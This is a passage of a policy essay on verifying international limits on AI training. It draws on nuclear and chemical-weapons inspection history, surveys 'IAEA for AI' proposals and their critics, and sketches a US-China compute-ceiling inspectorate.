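In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working out how the agency could check plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons. Both governments had declared some of this material surplus and wanted to show other countries that it would never be used in a warhead again. Some of it was still in the form of weapon parts, which the IAEA's staff could not lawfully examine.

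Their solution was an information barrier like the one Britain and Norway later developed. It showed a green or red light for each agreed threshold, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. American and Russian laboratories built prototypes, and lawyers drafted a model agreement that barred states from taking material back for weapons.

The three parties ended the initiative in September 2002 without putting any material under the new system. By then the Bush and Putin governments had little interest in it, and the parties had not settled who would pay or how long inspections would last. The work showed that an inspectorate can help two rivals design equipment for inspecting secret material, but also that a nearly finished method can go unused if neither government has promised to adopt it.

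### Proposals for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence", an international authority that would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or compute and could restrict deployment. They suggested that companies first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then enforce them.

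Altman returned to the idea at a staff meeting in October 2026, according to accounts of a report by The Information, a technology news site. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) says that he favoured a body that would audit the most powerful models before release and monitor compute use worldwide. Inc. Russia adds that the body would depend on China's cooperation. OpenAI has not committed to the idea and plans to choose a position within a year. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he also told staff the company must not lose ground to competitors.

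On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The registry would mostly be for declaring incidents, but the scientists also want independent oversight of the developers.

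Under MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the ceiling in the calculations above. A technical body would track chips and check their use, and members would supplement its work with their own intelligence gathering.

The two teams that analysed the Uppsala data disagree about where to begin. Chennery and colleagues recommend "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" in the near term, while governments prepare for an inspectorate. In this first stage, each government would oversee its own laboratories rather than a rival's, so Beijing would get little evidence about American companies unless the two governments also exchanged findings or inspectors.

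Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate from the start. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies supply voluntarily. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

The automatic trigger is a good answer to the OPCW's unused challenge inspections, but its value depends on how often it raises false alarms. If the system checked 200 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would trigger 104 unnecessary inspections a year. A site with its own generators might also leave little trace in grid data, and a cheating government would not volunteer readings.

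| Proposal | Who monitors | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | An international authority | The same authority |
| Altman, as reported in 2026 | A body like the IAEA | Left open |
| Scientists' letter | Independent overseers, with an international incident registry | Left for governments to work out |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A treaty body, with help from national intelligence | Member governments |
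| Chennery and colleagues | Each government at first, an inspectorate later | Each government at first |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A new inspectorate with automatic triggers | Left open |

Most of these proposals have more to say about monitoring than about judging, although governments have found judging harder to agree on.

### The sceptics

The IAEA's Rafael Grossi doubts that AI should have an equivalent agency. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported in a July 2026 headline that he opposed global control of AI, but his quoted answers were less sweeping. He said nobody could put what happens in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and claim to govern it. He then called for some common criteria and for working with leading companies to get minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Russia's nuclear company, Rosatom.

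Later that month, Grossi said that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, according to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*. He preferred a collaborative platform for agreeing on rules. He was speaking as a candidate for UN secretary-general, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto his candidacy, so he had a reason not to propose inspecting them. His objection is also stronger for deployment than for the largest training runs, which need hundreds of thousands of chips.

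Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was technically almost impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users and the technology's many civilian purposes. These are good reasons to doubt a ban on all dangerous uses, but much weaker reasons to doubt a ceiling that affects only a few very large projects.

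Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The letter also attributes some of them to an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. If better engineering is enough to prevent such incidents, national regulators could require it without a treaty. But national regulation would not help if a government wanted its developers to exceed an agreed limit.

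Wasil raises the objection that states created the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI might cause a comparable catastrophe. He also expects compliance with any agreement to weaken at times. But he thinks an AI agreement could succeed if it lasted long enough for researchers to learn how to control advanced systems.

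### Starting with two

In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the countries with the most advanced AI to exchange information and agree on common guardrails, according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he has since asked all member states to develop a framework with independent monitoring by next year. Many people would follow that order, with the United States and China agreeing first and an inspectorate coming later. This can work only if the two countries hold most of the capability, other countries can use their verification methods, and both governments eventually accept outside inspectors.

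The two countries hold about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. But a country with 1 per cent of the world's compute could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 170 days at the speed assumed earlier. If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year, then after three years that country could train an equally capable model in about three weeks. A two-country agreement might therefore work for a few years before other states had to join.

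The terms of the first two parties' agreement determine whether others can use their methods. Brazil and Argentina accounted for nuclear material much as the IAEA already did, so the agency could build on their system. But the INF Treaty's inspectors needed their own government's permission to disclose what they had learned. If an AI agreement had the same rule, a later inspectorate would lack years of readings that it could use to recognise normal activity, and it would inherit sensors that its staff had never been able to examine.

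There is much less reason to expect the two governments to accept outsiders later. Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles under three treaties and never handed any of that work to an international body. The Trilateral Initiative was their most serious attempt to involve one in checking weapons material, and they abandoned it. Brazil and Argentina did bring in the IAEA, but they opened negotiations with it when they announced reciprocal inspections.

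For chemical weapons, the bilateral half of the arrangement failed. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect the destruction of each other's stockpiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention let the OPCW do less wherever a bilateral agreement already covered the work. The bilateral agreement never took effect, so OPCW inspectors did all the inspections. If the two governments had postponed the inspectorate until their own system was running, there might have been no inspections.

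A safer arrangement would have the United States and China start together, include neutral staff from the first day, and set a date in the treaty for admitting other members.

### A design for a compute ceiling

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any model with 10²⁷ FLOP or more. A joint agency like ABACC, but with neutral staff, could divide the work as follows (the thresholds and quotas are illustrative).

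| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Declaring | Each government, for data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips and training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Visiting | Agency teams of the other country's nationals and neutral specialists |
| Seeing raw data | Both governments see chip counts and power readings; only neutral staff see code, weights and training records |
| Judging | Two American, two Chinese and three neutral commissioners, by at least five votes |
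| Informing other states | Neutral staff, in an annual report to all UN members |

China and the United States would each send officials to help count the other's chips, so each government would have evidence from its own people. When a check required access to code, the rival's officials would leave and neutral staff would work in a secured cluster inside the host country.

Each year the agency would visit 15 per cent of each country's declared sites, a rule borrowed from the CFE Treaty. If the United States had 160 sites and China 60, it would make 24 visits in the United States and 9 in China. The United States would probably complain about receiving more visits, but an equal quota of 16 per country would cover 27 per cent of Chinese sites and 10 per cent of American ones.

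Each government could also send the agency to any building in the other country five times a year to look for hidden sites. The government requesting an inspection would not have to publish an accusation or reveal its intelligence to the host.

Imagine that China's chips provide 620 million chip-days in a year and its declarations account for 585 million. The remaining 35 million exceed the 29 million needed for a forbidden run. The agency asks for an explanation, and the operator of one large site produces records of undeclared training, all of it below the ceiling. A mixed team confirms the number of chips and checks the power readings. Neutral staff then re-run samples of the training and verify another 10 million chip-days. That leaves 25 million unexplained, so China passes. Washington has seen the chip counts and power readings but not the code.

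The same method would need an extra step to work for the United States. Its chips provide about 4.5 billion chip-days a year, so an error of 1 per cent would leave 45 million unexplained. If inspectors could show that 80 per cent of American chips had links too slow for large-scale training, they would have to account for only the remaining 900 million chip-days. An error of 1 per cent would then leave 9 million unexplained, well under the amount needed for a forbidden run. This step would require limits on how American companies connected most of their chips, which the companies would resist.

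If the figures did not add up, the agency's staff would report the shortfall and the commission would decide whether it was a breach. A finding would need five of the seven votes, so neither government could block one against itself or secure one against its rival without all three neutral members. After a finding against one country, the other could exceed the ceiling. Refusing access for ten days would have the same effect unless five commissioners voted to allow more time. Both governments could still use their own intelligence and withdraw if they disagreed with the commission.

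Other states would learn from the annual report how many sites the agency had visited, how much chip time remained unexplained and whether either country had refused access. The report would leave out locations and technical secrets. A host could ask for further cuts, but the report would have to show where they were made.

Much would depend on the neutral commissioners. Few countries have enough AI expertise and the trust of both Washington and Beijing, and most of those buy American chips or depend on trade with China. Either government could put pressure on a commissioner's home country before a vote. Long fixed terms and a rule against dismissing commissioners midway would help, but neither would protect the home country from losing its chip supply.
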